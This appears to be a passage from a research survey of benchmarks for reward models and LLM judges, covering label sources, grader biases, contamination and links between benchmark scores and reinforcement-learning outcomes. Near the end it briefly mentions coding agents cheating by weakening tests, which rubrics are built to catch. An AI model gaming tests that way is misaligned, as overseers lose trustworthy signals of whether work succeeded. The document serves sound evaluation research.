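Precise instruction following has the most objective labels, because a program checks whether each response meets the constraint. All four responses to a prompt come from the same model, which keeps their general quality similar. In Math, the initial answer key comes from a vote among models, so the labels depend heavily on the later hand check. The Factuality labels depend mostly on the judgments of two LLMs. GPT-4o sorted the responses into accurate and inaccurate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the most accurate of each four, and the team discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two disagreed. The team spot-checked the rest, so an error that both judges missed could survive.

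Some of the wrong Factuality responses came from models told to insert subtle errors, and others contained mistakes that models made without being told to. The reward models were worse at catching the unintended mistakes, which is direct evidence that planted errors make a grader look better than it is.

The Ties domain covers questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." Its score combines two tests. Every correct answer must score above every wrong one, and the gap between the correct and wrong answers must be larger than the spread among the correct ones. A reward model that gives "red" 3.0, "green" 2.6 and "brown" 1.0 passes both tests, because the gap of 1.6 is larger than the spread of 0.4. One that gives them 6.0, 2.0 and 1.0 passes only the first. Reinforcement learning with this second set of scores would push a model towards always answering "red"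 more strongly than away from answering "brown".

### The leading scores

On average, reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench. INF-ORM, for instance, drops from 95.0 to 76.5. The overall score is a plain average of the six domain scores, so the 160 instruction-following prompts count as much as the 495 in Focus. These are some of the highest scores in the ICLR version of the paper.

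| Grader | Average | Math | Instructions | Factuality | Focus | Safety | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 77.6 | 66.3 | 84.6 | 98.4 | 96.7 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b (LLM judge) | 82.1 | 72.7 | 54.4 | 87.2 | 96.8 | 91.3 | 90.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (LLM judge) | 79.5 | 89.8 | 61.9 | 75.5 | 80.5 | 88.1 | 81.1 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 76.5 | 69.9 | 41.9 | 74.1 | 90.3 | 96.4 | 86.2 |
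| Claude Opus 4 (LLM judge) | 76.5 | 74.9 | 41.9 | 82.7 | 86.2 | 89.5 | 83.7 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 date from 2025, and both companies have since released much stronger models, so the table doesn't show what the best current judges would score. The differences between domains are still informative, with Gemini beating the leader by 12 points in Math and trailing it by 18 in Focus. Land and Bikel found a similar split. Relative to their own overall level, reward models did better on preference benchmarks and worse on factual multiple-choice questions.

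The leader's score may overstate its quality. Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward-V2's 8B Llama model agreed with 78% of the labels they had identified as wrong, compared with 38% for other reward models. A grader that judged quality would tend to disagree with those labels. The developers drew the model's 40 million training pairs from public preference data, so it may have learned answers that overlap with the benchmarks, or the developers may have tuned their data and model choices to benchmark scores. Land and Bikel can't tell which from the responses alone, but either would mean that the model's lead is partly an artefact.

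### Whether a higher score means a more useful reward model

Malik and colleagues tested this first with best-of-N selection. They used Tulu 3 8B SFT, a small open model, to write 16 candidate answers for each prompt from seven evaluations covering mathematics, code, instruction following, general knowledge, reasoning and chat. They then used each of 113 reward models to select the highest-scoring candidate for each prompt. The reward models' average results across the evaluations had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. Of the benchmark's six domains, Factuality had the strongest correlation, even though it relied on LLM judges for its labels. Scores in the Math domain predicted results in mathematics and code especially well.

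The team chose a weak generator because stronger models got so many of the 16 candidates right that the choice of reward model mattered less, and results on the seven evaluations stopped correlating with one another. So the 0.87 may not hold for the models developers now use.

Such a correlation also depends on how widely the reward models vary. The paper gives full results for 17 models, including three that the team deliberately trained on reversed preferences. Across all 17, the correlation between benchmark score and best-of-N result works out to just over 0.9. Without those three, it is 0.66. The benchmark is very useful for identifying a broken reward model, but less reliable for choosing among decent ones.

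The link with reinforcement learning results was much weaker. Malik and colleagues used the same 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, and tested the resulting models on nine evaluations. The starting model averaged 54.1. A version its developers had trained directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model, averaged 60.3.

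| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 average | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model family and similar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same family, preferences reversed | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Same family, different training prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

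Among the nine matched models, the benchmark score made almost no difference to the PPO result. The one that scored 49.8 produced a model averaging 60.2, and the best result came from one that scored 55.6. The three built on Llama Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and were the best selectors, yet the top scorer improved the trained model by only 0.4 points. Without the three spoiled models, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is negative, about −0.7. This mostly reflects which models were in the experiment, since the mismatched ones happened to have high scores, but it shows how badly a developer could do by choosing the top model on the leaderboard.

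Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should start from the same lineage as the model it will train. Here the mismatch was fairly small, since Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both descend from the same base model. The last row shows that training prompts mattered too. The gap remained when the team reran the Llama-based models with a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model. The same pattern appeared on the first RewardBench and on Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark from 2024, so the problem extends beyond RewardBench 2. It is also consistent with the results of Shum and colleagues, whose two reward models for coding agents performed nearly equally in selection but very differently in training.

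The evidence is narrow. All the PPO runs trained the same 8B model, only five of the reward models were mismatched, and every reward model had to split text into tokens in the same way as the model it trained. The paper doesn't establish why lineage matters so much. It does report that, across 977 prompts answered by eight models, reward models ranked the output of their own base model or its relatives slightly higher than other reward models did. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to their own base model and prompts.

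### Length, tone and other shortcuts

RM-Bench, another benchmark from 2024, tests whether a reward model can recognise a correct answer when the wrong one looks better. In its Easy setting, the correct response has the more elaborate style, while in Hard it is short and plain and the wrong one is longer or better formatted. Of RM-Bench's 1,327 prompts, 757 are code or mathematics questions with automatically checked answers, according to *Patterning in Practice* (2026). The same paper lists Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 at 88.9% on Easy and 42.1% on Hard, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing, although the model scores 75.3 on RewardBench 2.

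Newer models can do much better on Hard, where a version of Skywork-Reward-V2 trained on all 40 million pairs scores 93.5%. That looks like a real advance against length bias, though some doubt remains because the model belongs to the family that agreed so often with wrong labels. Land and Bikel also found that RM-Bench's forced brevity sometimes spoils the correct answer. A grader that prefers a detailed response with a minor flaw isn't necessarily biased if the chosen response is so terse that it is less useful.

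Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, try to separate a grader's biases from its inability to tell which response is better. Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, covers 12 biases, including preferences for longer, more confident or more cheerful answers. They start with pairs of responses that people have compared, then add one of these features without changing which response is better. For example, they make a false statement sound more confident by writing "Undoubtedly, 0.11 is greater than 0.9." The bias score counts only pairs that the grader judged correctly before the change, so a grader that can't compare decimals doesn't count as biased towards confidence.

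Zhou and colleagues tested seven reward models and 11 LLM judges and found substantial biases in both groups, although individual graders varied widely. Training on examples with the same kinds of misleading features reduced the biases and mostly preserved the graders' general ability. But the starting labels are human preferences, and another model checks that each edit hasn't changed which answer is better. The results therefore show that irrelevant features can sway graders but don't measure how often graders accept objectively wrong work.

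High benchmark scores don't rule out social biases either. Across 24 reward models, Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that scores on the first RewardBench correlated at 0.80 with accuracy on labelled questions about safety, morality and ethics, but at −0.37 with avoiding gender stereotypes. They also found that a badly posed test can make a capable grader score poorly. On pairs of short texts about everyday moral judgement, INF-ORM chose correctly 39.4% of the time when the prompt was a fixed general question and 99.6% of the time when the prompt stated what kind of response to prefer.

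## Benchmarks built from answers that can be checked

RewardBench has objective labels for only about half its prompts, and writing style may reveal which answer is correct in its maths pairs. Researchers can reduce both problems by building grader benchmarks from existing benchmarks that test models on tasks such as answering exam questions or writing programs.

### From a task benchmark to a test of graders

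The designs below vary in detail, but most follow these steps.

1. Take tasks that a program can mark, using hidden tests or an answer key.
2. Have one model answer each task many times.
3. Run the checker on every answer to label it right or wrong.
4. Drop tasks where every answer is right or every answer is wrong, because they give a grader nothing to choose between.
5. Remove duplicates, and answers that failed only because of their formatting.
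6. Hide the labels and ask the grader to choose from a pair, pick the best of a long list or rank the list.

Suppose a model writes 32 patches for the shop page and 12 of them pass all four hidden tests. Pairing each working patch with each broken one gives 12 × 20 = 240 pairs, which can be labeled from the test results without anyone reading the patches. The broken patches also contain mistakes that a model made while trying to succeed. This matters because Malik and colleagues found that reward models were worse at catching such mistakes than planted ones.

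Tan and colleagues give three reasons for taking both answers in a pair from the same model. If a strong model wrote the right answer and a weak model wrote the wrong one, the error might be too easy to spot. Models also have recognisable styles, so a judge could choose by style without checking the content. Finally, judges tend to favour text from their own model, and this bias is hard to measure when several models wrote the answers.

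The disadvantage is that the pairs are unusually hard for the model that wrote them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 64.3% of pairs correctly when GPT-4o wrote the answers, but only 44.8% when it wrote them itself. For a fair comparison, researchers should leave the generating model out of the ranking or repeat the test with answers from another model.

### Choosing from 32 responses

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) applied the method on a large scale in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model stands in for people's preferences). Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), draws on five others: MMLU-Pro (college-level exam questions), MATH, GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MBPP-Plus (short Python programs) and IFEval (instruction-following tasks that a program can check). Four models from 2024 answered each selected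 prompt 32 times. With some exceptions, the team kept only prompts that the model got right between 10% and 90% of the time. That left 2,555 prompts and 81,760 responses.

PPE measures graders in three ways. The first is best-of-N accuracy, plotted as a curve for 1 to 32 candidates. Adding candidates raises the chance that one is right, but also the chance that a wrong one gets a very high score. On MBPP-Plus, the curves of many reward models rose and then fell. Frick and colleagues record each curve's highest point, its end point and its average squared error relative to perfect selection. The second measure is AUC, calculated after rescaling the scores for each prompt to run from 0 to 1. The third is accuracy on five pairs of responses per prompt. This measure also works for LLM judges, which can't easily compare 32 responses at once.

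These are some of the pair accuracies, in percent.

| Grader | MMLU-Pro | MATH | GPQA | MBPP-Plus | IFEval | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 77 | 79 | 59 | 68 | 62 | 69 |
| Claude 3.5 (LLM judge) | 81 | 86 | 63 | 54 | 58 | 68 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 62 | 68 | 55 | 74 | 62 | 64 |
| Baseline that prefers the longer response | 48 | 50 | 48 | 31 | 52 | 46 |

Using a single model doesn't remove every superficial cue. The baseline, which prefers the longer program, was right on only 31% of the programming pairs, so preferring the shorter program would have scored up to 69%. Only one of the other 15 graders in the paper's comparison scored above 69%. A good score on MBPP-Plus may therefore partly reflect a preference for short programs.

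Frick and colleagues then checked whether the scores predict how good a model becomes after training. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Nine reward models scored the responses, and the team paired each reward model's top choice with a random lower-ranked response. They trained one copy of the Llama model on each reward model's pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the other. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous answers, cast 12,190 votes comparing the trained models with one another and with unaltered Llama models.

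The resulting ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, compared with 1178 for the starting model. Four of the nine trained models rated slightly below the starting model, although the differences were within the margin of error. A reward model's accuracy on a separate part of PPE, made up of 16,038 human votes, predicted these ratings best, ahead of the correctness measures. This is unsurprising, since the ratings also came from human votes. After Frick and colleagues adjusted the final ratings for style, the vote-based measures predicted them slightly less well, while the correctness measures did as well as before.

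Nine reward models are too few to settle the question. Calculated from the published figures, the correlation between average accuracy on the correctness pairs and the final rating is about 0.6. Leaving out Athene-RM-70B, which came first on both, lowers it to about 0.3. (Several of PPE's authors also helped build the Athene models, but the voters didn't know which models they were rating.) Frick and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one base model, and that DPO learns from a fixed set of responses, so a reward model may need different qualities to work well with other algorithms. Malik and colleagues, who used PPO instead, found that benchmark scores only roughly predicted the results.

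### Pairs that are hard to tell apart

Tan and colleagues designed JudgeBench to be difficult. They reasoned that if a model answers a question correctly only some of the time, it will also often fail to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. GPT-4o wrote all the responses, and 350 pairs remained after filtering: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding.

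An LLM judge sees each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. It gets the point only if it chooses correctly both times, or chooses correctly once and calls a tie the other time. A judge that always prefers the first response scores zero, and one that guesses independently each time averages 25%. The paper's 50% baseline fits a judge that guesses once and then picks the same response after the order is reversed. Reversing the order is also sensible for code, because *CodeJudgeBench* (2026) found that all 26 judges it tested on coding tasks were sensitive to changes such as the order of the responses, the names of variables and misleading comments.

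The original scores are now mostly of historical interest. GPT-4o scored 56.6% when the prompt asked it to work out its own answer first, and 50.9% with a simpler prompt that didn't. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the best reward model both scored 64.3%. Models trained to reason at length before answering did much better. The highest score was o3-mini's 80.9%, and it judged all 42 coding pairs correctly.

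Recent open-weight models have passed that score. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 93.5% for Kimi-K3, 90.9% for Qwen3.6-27B and 88.3% for Gemma-4-31B, though DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored only 71.4%. These results come from 154 pairs in a larger JudgeBench collection, so the comparison with the older scores is approximate. JudgeBench can still identify a weak judge, but the top two models differ by only four pairs, which leaves little room to separate the strongest ones.

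Tan and colleagues also tested whether judging an answer is easier than producing one. They had four models solve the JudgeBench questions, and three were about as accurate at solving as at judging. The pattern differed by subject, for example in GPT-4o's results.

| GPT-4o | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving the question | 48.7% | 53.1% | 58.9% | 73.8% | 54.6% |
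| Judging the pair | 50.7% | 54.1% | 75.0% | 59.5% | 56.6% |

All four models were better at judging than solving in maths, but the reverse was true in coding. This is likely because a judge can solve a maths problem itself and look for the response with the same answer. That works less well in coding, because two correct programs can look completely different.

### Ranking partly correct programs

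In *Scoring Verifiers*, Ficek, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) give partial credit by scoring each program on the share of tests it passes. The flawed shop patch, which passes three of four, would get 0.75.

They started with HumanEval and MBPP, two widely used sets of short programming problems, and had GPT-4o write many solutions to each problem. One prompt asked for correct code, and another asked for "somewhat incorrect" code and suggested errors such as ignoring the last element of a list, so some of the errors are deliberate. The team ran the tests, removed solutions with duplicate scores, and discarded those that failed completely because of crashes or syntax errors. For each problem, they kept solutions whose scores were spread as evenly as possible, ideally close to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

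A benchmark needs many tests per problem to make fine distinctions between solutions. The ranking benchmark built from the original MBPP averages only three, so it can't separate solutions into five levels. The extended versions, HE-R+ and MBPP-R+, average 764 and 109 tests per problem, and each problem has at least five solutions with different scores. Ficek and colleagues measure how often a grader puts the best solution first and the worst last, how well its ranking matches the true one, and how far its scores are from the true pass rates.

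One study had LLMs write ten tests for each problem, ran the solutions against those tests, and compared the resulting rankings with those of reward models. On HE-R+, o3-mini's tests put the best solution first 88.2% of the time, compared with 79.1% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's tests and 77.4% for the best reward model, AceCodeRM-32B. The gap between Qwen's tests and AceCodeRM-32B was wider for the worst solution, which Qwen's tests put last 80.7% of the time and AceCodeRM-32B 53.5%.

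Ficek and colleagues suggest that ranking wrong solutions may be partly subjective, since broken code can still have merit. This is a fair defence of the reward models, because one misplaced line can make a nearly finished program fail every test, while a program that always returns zero might pass a quarter of them.

The top solution is always the benchmark's own reference solution, while GPT-4o wrote nearly all the others. A reward model could learn to recognise the difference in style, which is also a weakness of RewardBench's maths pairs. Style doesn't affect the tests the LLMs wrote themselves, because these depend only on what the code does when it runs. But the tests became much less useful when the LLMs saw a possibly wrong solution before writing them, because the models tended to go along with the solution.

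### Graders that have the reference answer

Pair tests can't show whether a grader would accept a wrong answer shown alone. Developers who train models on problems with known answers need a grader that can judge whether a single response matches the reference answer. Simple text matching fails when a correct response is written differently from the reference, such as an unsimplified formula or a list in a different order.

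*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests grading against a reference answer. The team collected reasoning problems from 41 sources and had 22 models answer them. At least two people checked each selected response, and a third settled disagreements. The benchmark has 1,000 questions, each with one right and one wrong response, split equally among four answer types: numbers, expressions, multiple choice and short text. Its labels are human judgments, but narrow ones, because the annotators also had the reference answer.

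A rule-based program called math-verify judged 67.0% of the 2,000 responses correctly, ranging from 85.6% for numeric answers to 51.6% for text answers. Several LLMs exceeded 95%. Without the reference answer, Qwen3-32B's accuracy dropped from 95.8% to 78.9%. General-purpose reward models, which don't use a reference, were tested on picking the right response from each pair. Four that scored between 88.5% and 93.3% on RewardBench scored between 62.4% and 69.6% here.

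For a harder version, Yan and colleagues selected responses on which five strong LLMs split three to two, then had people label them. The best graders, gpt-oss-120b and CompassVerifier-32B, scored 87.9%. But 709 of the 1,000 responses are wrong, so a grader that rejected everything would score 70.9%, just below GPT-4o's 72.6%. Yan and colleagues attribute the imbalance to larger models' tendency to accept wrong answers. The selection method also puts the five LLMs at a disadvantage. For each response, at least two of them were wrong, so their average accuracy couldn't be much above 60%.

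Yan and colleagues also used several graders as the reward when training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths problems. Graders with high VerifyBench scores produced clear gains, while weaker ones could make the model worse. This is encouraging evidence that the benchmark measures something useful, but it comes from one small model and one subject.

A reference answer may not help as much on other tasks. *AgentJudgeBench*, which covers 3,808 workflows in which agents call software tools, found that giving judges the ground truth sometimes lowered their accuracy, possibly because an agent can often reach the goal by a different route from the reference.

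### Code quality beyond passing tests

Tests require code that runs on its own. Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) argue in *Themis* that this excludes most real software, which depends on other packages. Tests also miss qualities such as readability and security. Their benchmark, Themis-CodeRewardBench, therefore evaluates reward models on five criteria, using about 8,900 pairs of programs in eight languages. The labels become less objective further down this table.

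| Criterion | Pairs (approximate) | Where the labels come from |
|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | 4,780 | mostly test results and known or planted bugs; 17% from GitHub changes |
| Execution speed | 1,310 | 82% from existing datasets of faster and slower programs, mostly checked by execution; the rest from GitHub changes |
| Security | 990 | 78% from GitHub changes; the rest from known vulnerabilities, code-analysis tools and fixes written by LLMs |
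| Memory use | 290 | 87% from GitHub changes; the rest from changes that people checked |
| Readability and maintainability | 1,500 | 91% from GitHub changes; the rest checked by a code-analysis tool |

The GitHub pairs come from changes to a single file that developers merged into a project and didn't later reverse. The version after the change counts as better. Several LLMs had to agree on the purpose of each change, such as saving memory, and an LLM then wrote an instruction for the pair. These labels reflect the developers' preference, filtered by LLMs' opinions. If a developer intended to save memory but the change made no difference, the newer version would still count as better.

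Most existing reward models did well only on functional correctness. AceMath-72B-RM, for example, chose correctly in 84.8% of the functional correctness pairs but in 53.3% of the memory pairs, which is close to chance. Paul and colleagues' own Themis-RM-32B scored 94.3% on functional correctness and between 85.0% and 95.2% on the other criteria. They collected much of its training data from GitHub in the same way as the benchmark, so it was trained on this kind of label. To limit the overlap, they took the training changes from different projects and earlier dates.

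They also ran a test in which all the labels came from running code. Models wrote 40 solutions per problem in each of three languages, and the team compared the reward models' rankings with the test results. Athene-RM-70B and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B were almost equally accurate on the functional correctness pairs, at 87.7% and 87.3%. But Skywork's rankings correlated with the test results at 0.37 to 0.39, while Athene's correlated at −0.06 to 0.13. A developer who wanted to rank many candidates would have learned little from the pair scores. Themis-RM-32B did best, with correlations of 0.50 to 0.54.

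### What these benchmarks leave out

The most obvious omission is work that no program can mark. Yan and colleagues excluded proofs and open-ended questions, and JudgeBench covers only exam-style questions and coding problems. A judge with an excellent score on either may still assess an essay or a research plan poorly. Frick and colleagues cover such work with human votes, and Paul and colleagues with developers' choices, but both bring back the opinions that objective labels were meant to avoid.

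A correct final answer can also follow from bad reasoning. Cao and colleagues note that a response with the right answer may give a less complete explanation than the alternative. Multiple-choice questions make the problem worse. Suppose a model can work out a four-option question on 20% of its attempts and guesses on the rest. It will guess correctly on another 20% of attempts, so half of its correct responses are lucky guesses. A judge that recognised sound reasoning perfectly but relied on nothing else would have to guess on half the pairs, and would score 75%.

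Frick and colleagues use a 10% cutoff partly to remove such lucky answers, but this question would pass it because it is answered correctly 40% of the time. Lucky guesses may be one reason no grader in their main comparison exceeded 63% on GPQA, whose questions have four options.

Contamination is harder to rule out. If a grader has seen a question and its answer in training, it can pick the right response without checking the work. Tan and colleagues suspected that RewardBench had this problem, and they drew many of JudgeBench's questions from LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, which regularly add new ones. But JudgeBench's pairs have been public since 2024, so exposure to them could explain some of the recent rise in scores.

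Frick and colleagues accept that leakage is "a very real possibility" but say they can collect new votes at any time and apply the same method to newer task benchmarks. New questions would help. New answers would too, because the responses in PPE and JudgeBench contain the mistakes of 2024 models. Many of Paul and colleagues' pairs avoid the most familiar coding problems, but the GitHub changes date from 2019 to 2021 and were public long before the reward models existed. A model may have seen the newer version of a file many times and prefer it because it is familiar.

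## Judges of code patches checked by running the tests

The programming problems in JudgeBench and similar benchmarks are short enough for a judge to read in full, but a bug fix in a real project can depend on code in many other files. To test a judge on such fixes, researchers have agents attempt tasks with hidden tests, such as those in SWE-bench Verified, and label each patch by its test results. The judge must predict the label without running the project's code.

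Where good tests exist, running them is the better check. But every project needs its own environment, which takes time and money to build, and most new tasks come with no hidden tests. A developer who wants to skip running the tests needs to know how much accuracy they would lose.

The judges in these experiments receive different inputs. Shum and colleagues give their reward model the whole trajectory, including the output of any tests the agent wrote and ran itself. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) does the same with a prompted LLM. Raghavendra and colleagues show the judge only the issue, a rubric and the final patch, because earlier research had found that an agent's stated reasoning could sway the verdict. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) and *PATCHEVAL* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) also supply the reference solution, so the judge decides whether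 two patches have the same effect, which is usually easier than deciding whether one patch works. For the shop page, the judge would see that the developers put the check below the filter and the agent put it above, and would only have to work out whether that changes the effect.

### SWE-RM, a reward model trained on test results

To train SWE-RM, Shum and colleagues collected more than 400,000 runs of Qwen3-Coder-Flash, Qwen3-Coder-Max and Claude Sonnet 4 on tasks from four public collections. They labelled each run by checking whether its patch passed the tests that the real fix had turned from failing to passing. A patch that fixed the issue but broke something else could therefore count as a success. They dropped tasks that no run had solved, since the usual cause was an unfair test or a vague description. About 100,000 usable runs remained.

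SWE-RM's score is the probability the model gives to YES divided by the total it gives to YES and NO. For example, if it gives 0.6 to YES and 0.2 to NO, the score is 0.75.

Trajectories can be very long. When Shum and colleagues limited the input to 32,000 tokens, only 12.5% of trajectories fit, and picking the best of 32 solved 67.4% of tasks. With a limit of 256,000 tokens, every trajectory fit, and picking the best of 32 solved 74.4% of tasks.

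For the evaluation, an agent attempted each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified 32 times, which gave 16,000 labelled runs. Shum and colleagues counted how many tasks were solved by the run the grader picked from the 32. Over all 16,000 runs, they also measured AUC (how often a successful run outscores a failed one) and calibration error (how far scores are from actual success rates). The two reward models mentioned earlier were early versions of this model. They were almost equally good at selection but differed widely in AUC and calibration error.

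| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Successes to failures in training | 2 to 1 | 1 to 4 |
| Agents that produced the training runs | Qwen3-Coder and Claude | Claude only |
| Task collections | several | one |
| Gain from selection | 4.7 points | 4.5 points |
| AUC | 0.095 higher than B | 0.095 lower than A |
| Calibration error | about a third of B's | about three times A's |
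| Reinforcement learning | steady improvement | instability, then collapse |

### Why selection hid the difference

Selection depends only on the top score for each task, while reinforcement learning uses every score. Shum and colleagues used GSPO, which compares 16 attempts at the same task. It subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes attempts with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

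Here is an invented grader scoring four patches for the shop page, with an average score of 0.65.

| Patch | Works? | Score | Score minus average | Training makes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.9 | +0.25 | more likely |
| 2 | yes | 0.2 | −0.45 | less likely |
| 3 | no | 0.8 | +0.15 | more likely |
| 4 | no | 0.7 | +0.05 | more likely |

The grader selects patch 1, which works, so it looks perfect on this task. But training with the grader reinforces both broken patches, and its strongest effect is to discourage a patch that works.

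Shum and colleagues treat 1 − AUC as the share of pairs, each with one successful and one failed run, that push training in the wrong direction. By this measure, version B's share was almost 10 percentage points higher than version A's. The figure is rough because the AUC pools runs from all 500 tasks, while training compares attempts at the same task.

Their argument about calibration is less convincing. They reason that a perfectly calibrated grader would give the right update on average. But a grader that gives every patch the same score can be perfectly calibrated, and the agent learns nothing from training on its scores. Subtracting the average score on a task cancels any error that raises all of that task's scores equally. Uneven errors can still harm training, and version B was overconfident in some score ranges and underconfident in others. Since the two versions also differed in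 AUC and training data, the experiment can't show how much calibration mattered.

Two other comparisons also suggest that selection results alone are a poor guide. On runs by Qwen3-Coder-Max, a grader trained on one success for every four failures was slightly better at selection than one trained on two successes for every failure (71.8% compared with 71.0%). But its AUC was lower (0.742 compared with 0.755), and its calibration error was more than twice as high (0.299 compared with 0.121). Shum and colleagues also tried using a grader trained on only 5,000 examples as the reward. Its selection results were comparable, but the agent trained with it solved 15.0% of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench, compared with 31.3% for an agent trained with the finished SWE-RM.

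A good AUC doesn't guarantee good selection either. On Qwen3-Coder-Flash's runs, an older grader from the SWE-Gym project had an AUC of 0.776, close to the finished SWE-RM's 0.783. But the older grader's picks solved 51.2% of tasks, slightly fewer than random picks would, while SWE-RM's solved 62.0%. The older grader accepts only 32,000 tokens, which may explain part of the gap.

### What SWE-RM added

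These are the finished model's results on SWE-bench Verified.

| Agent | Average run | SWE-RM's pick from 32 | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Flash | 51.6% | 62.0% | 0.783 | 0.051 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Max | 67.0% | 74.6% | 0.768 | 0.047 |

The gains are substantial given that SWE-RM still ranks the failed run first in more than a fifth of pairs. SWE-RM also beat a system from the DeepSWE project that writes and runs its own tests. The runs that system picked solved 54.6% of tasks for Flash and 67.6% for Max.

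Shum and colleagues got their best reinforcement learning results by combining SWE-RM's score with real test results. A run that resolved the issue received a reward of 1 plus its score, a finished run that failed received just its score, and an unfinished run received its score minus 0.5. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, a failed run could never receive more than a successful one, however inaccurate the score. The score could still put failed runs in the wrong order. For example, an unfinished run that scored 0.9 would receive 0.4, more than a finished run that failed and scored 0.1.

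An agent trained on SWE-RM's scores combined with test results solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on a single attempt, compared with 51.8% for one trained on test results alone. The combined reward also came first on four other benchmarks, beating tests alone by 1.5 to 2.5 points. With SWE-RM as the only reward, the agent learned faster at first but levelled off lower on SWE-bench Verified. On the other four benchmarks, it did about as well as the agent trained on tests alone.

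### One model call or an agent that explores

SWE-RM reads the record of a run but can't look anything up. Ugare and Chandra tested whether a judge does better when it can explore the project. Their judge decides whether an agent's patch and the reference solution would get the same test results. It can take up to 100 steps to read files and search the code, and it can run small scripts to check how the programming language behaves. It can't run the project or its tests, or look at the commit history.

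Exploring the code can help a judge compare patches, as with a bug in the web framework Django. Two patches were meant to print the last two digits of years before 1000. One called `format(year, "04d")` and kept the last two characters, while the other took the remainder after dividing the year by 100. With Python's built-in `format`, both would turn 476 into 76, and a judge with an ordinary prompt called the patches equivalent. But Django's file defines its own `format`, which takes a date, so the first patch crashes. Another judge searched for the definition and found the problem.

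The judge that found it used a template that Ugare and Chandra call semi-formal reasoning. The judge has to write down what each patch changes, trace each test through both versions of the code, and then either name a test that would give different results or conclude that none would.

Ugare and Chandra's main comparison used 200 patches, half of them correct, written by an agent running Gemini 3 Pro. Judging each patch by how closely its text matched the reference solution was at most 73% accurate, and the LLM judges did better.

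| Judge | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One call, with the issue and both patches | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| One call, with the changed files as well | 82.0% | 87.5% |
| Exploring agent, ordinary prompt | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| Exploring agent, template | 91.5% | 93.0% |

Exploring with an ordinary prompt changed Opus 4.5's score by only half a point, or one patch. The template added six points, or 12 patches, and took about twice as many steps. The exploring agents could also read the tests that the correct patch had to pass, while the single-call judges couldn't, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of exploring.

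Ugare and Chandra separated the two kinds of error in another experiment, using 170 pairs of patches that agents wrote for the same bugs. They chose many pairs that looked alike but had different test results. A false positive here means calling such a pair equivalent, which treats a broken patch as being as good as a working one.

| Claude Opus 4.5 | Ordinary prompt | Template |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78.2% | 88.8% |
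| False positive rate | 21.4% | 17.1% |
| Equivalent pairs wrongly called different | 22.0% | 7.0% |
| Average steps | 10 | 28 |

The template removed two-thirds of the wrong rejections but only a fifth of the false positives, which fell from 15 to 12 of about 70 pairs. Under the guessing model that Thakur and colleagues use, the template made the judge more able, raising the share of pairs it properly evaluates from 0.57 to 0.76. It also made the judge more lenient, raising its chance of guessing "equivalent" on the rest from 0.49 to 0.71.

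The remaining mistakes with the template on the 200 patches had three main causes. Sometimes the judge assumed what a function did without tracing it fully. It also guessed the behaviour of outside libraries from function names when it couldn't see their code. In other cases, it noticed a real difference but wrongly concluded that it wouldn't affect the tests.

Ugare and Chandra suggest that 93% approaches the reliability needed for reinforcement learning rewards. They didn't train a model to test this, and half the patches in their sample were correct. If a judge had the template's error rates from the 170 pairs and one in five attempts at a task succeeded, only about 58% of the patches it accepted would be correct. Those pairs were deliberately difficult, so the figure would probably be higher for ordinary patches.

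### Checklists written from the repository

Raghavendra and colleagues grade patches using a rubric and no reference solution. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explores the project for up to 30 turns and writes the rubric. It can read the project's existing tests but not the hidden ones. GPT-5 then grades each patch on whether the edits are small and in the right place, whether the patch does what the issue asks, whether it avoids cheating (by weakening tests, for example) and whether the code should run properly.

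Two agents, one running Qwen3-32B and the other Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, each wrote 16 patches per task. Raghavendra and colleagues compared several ways to pick one.

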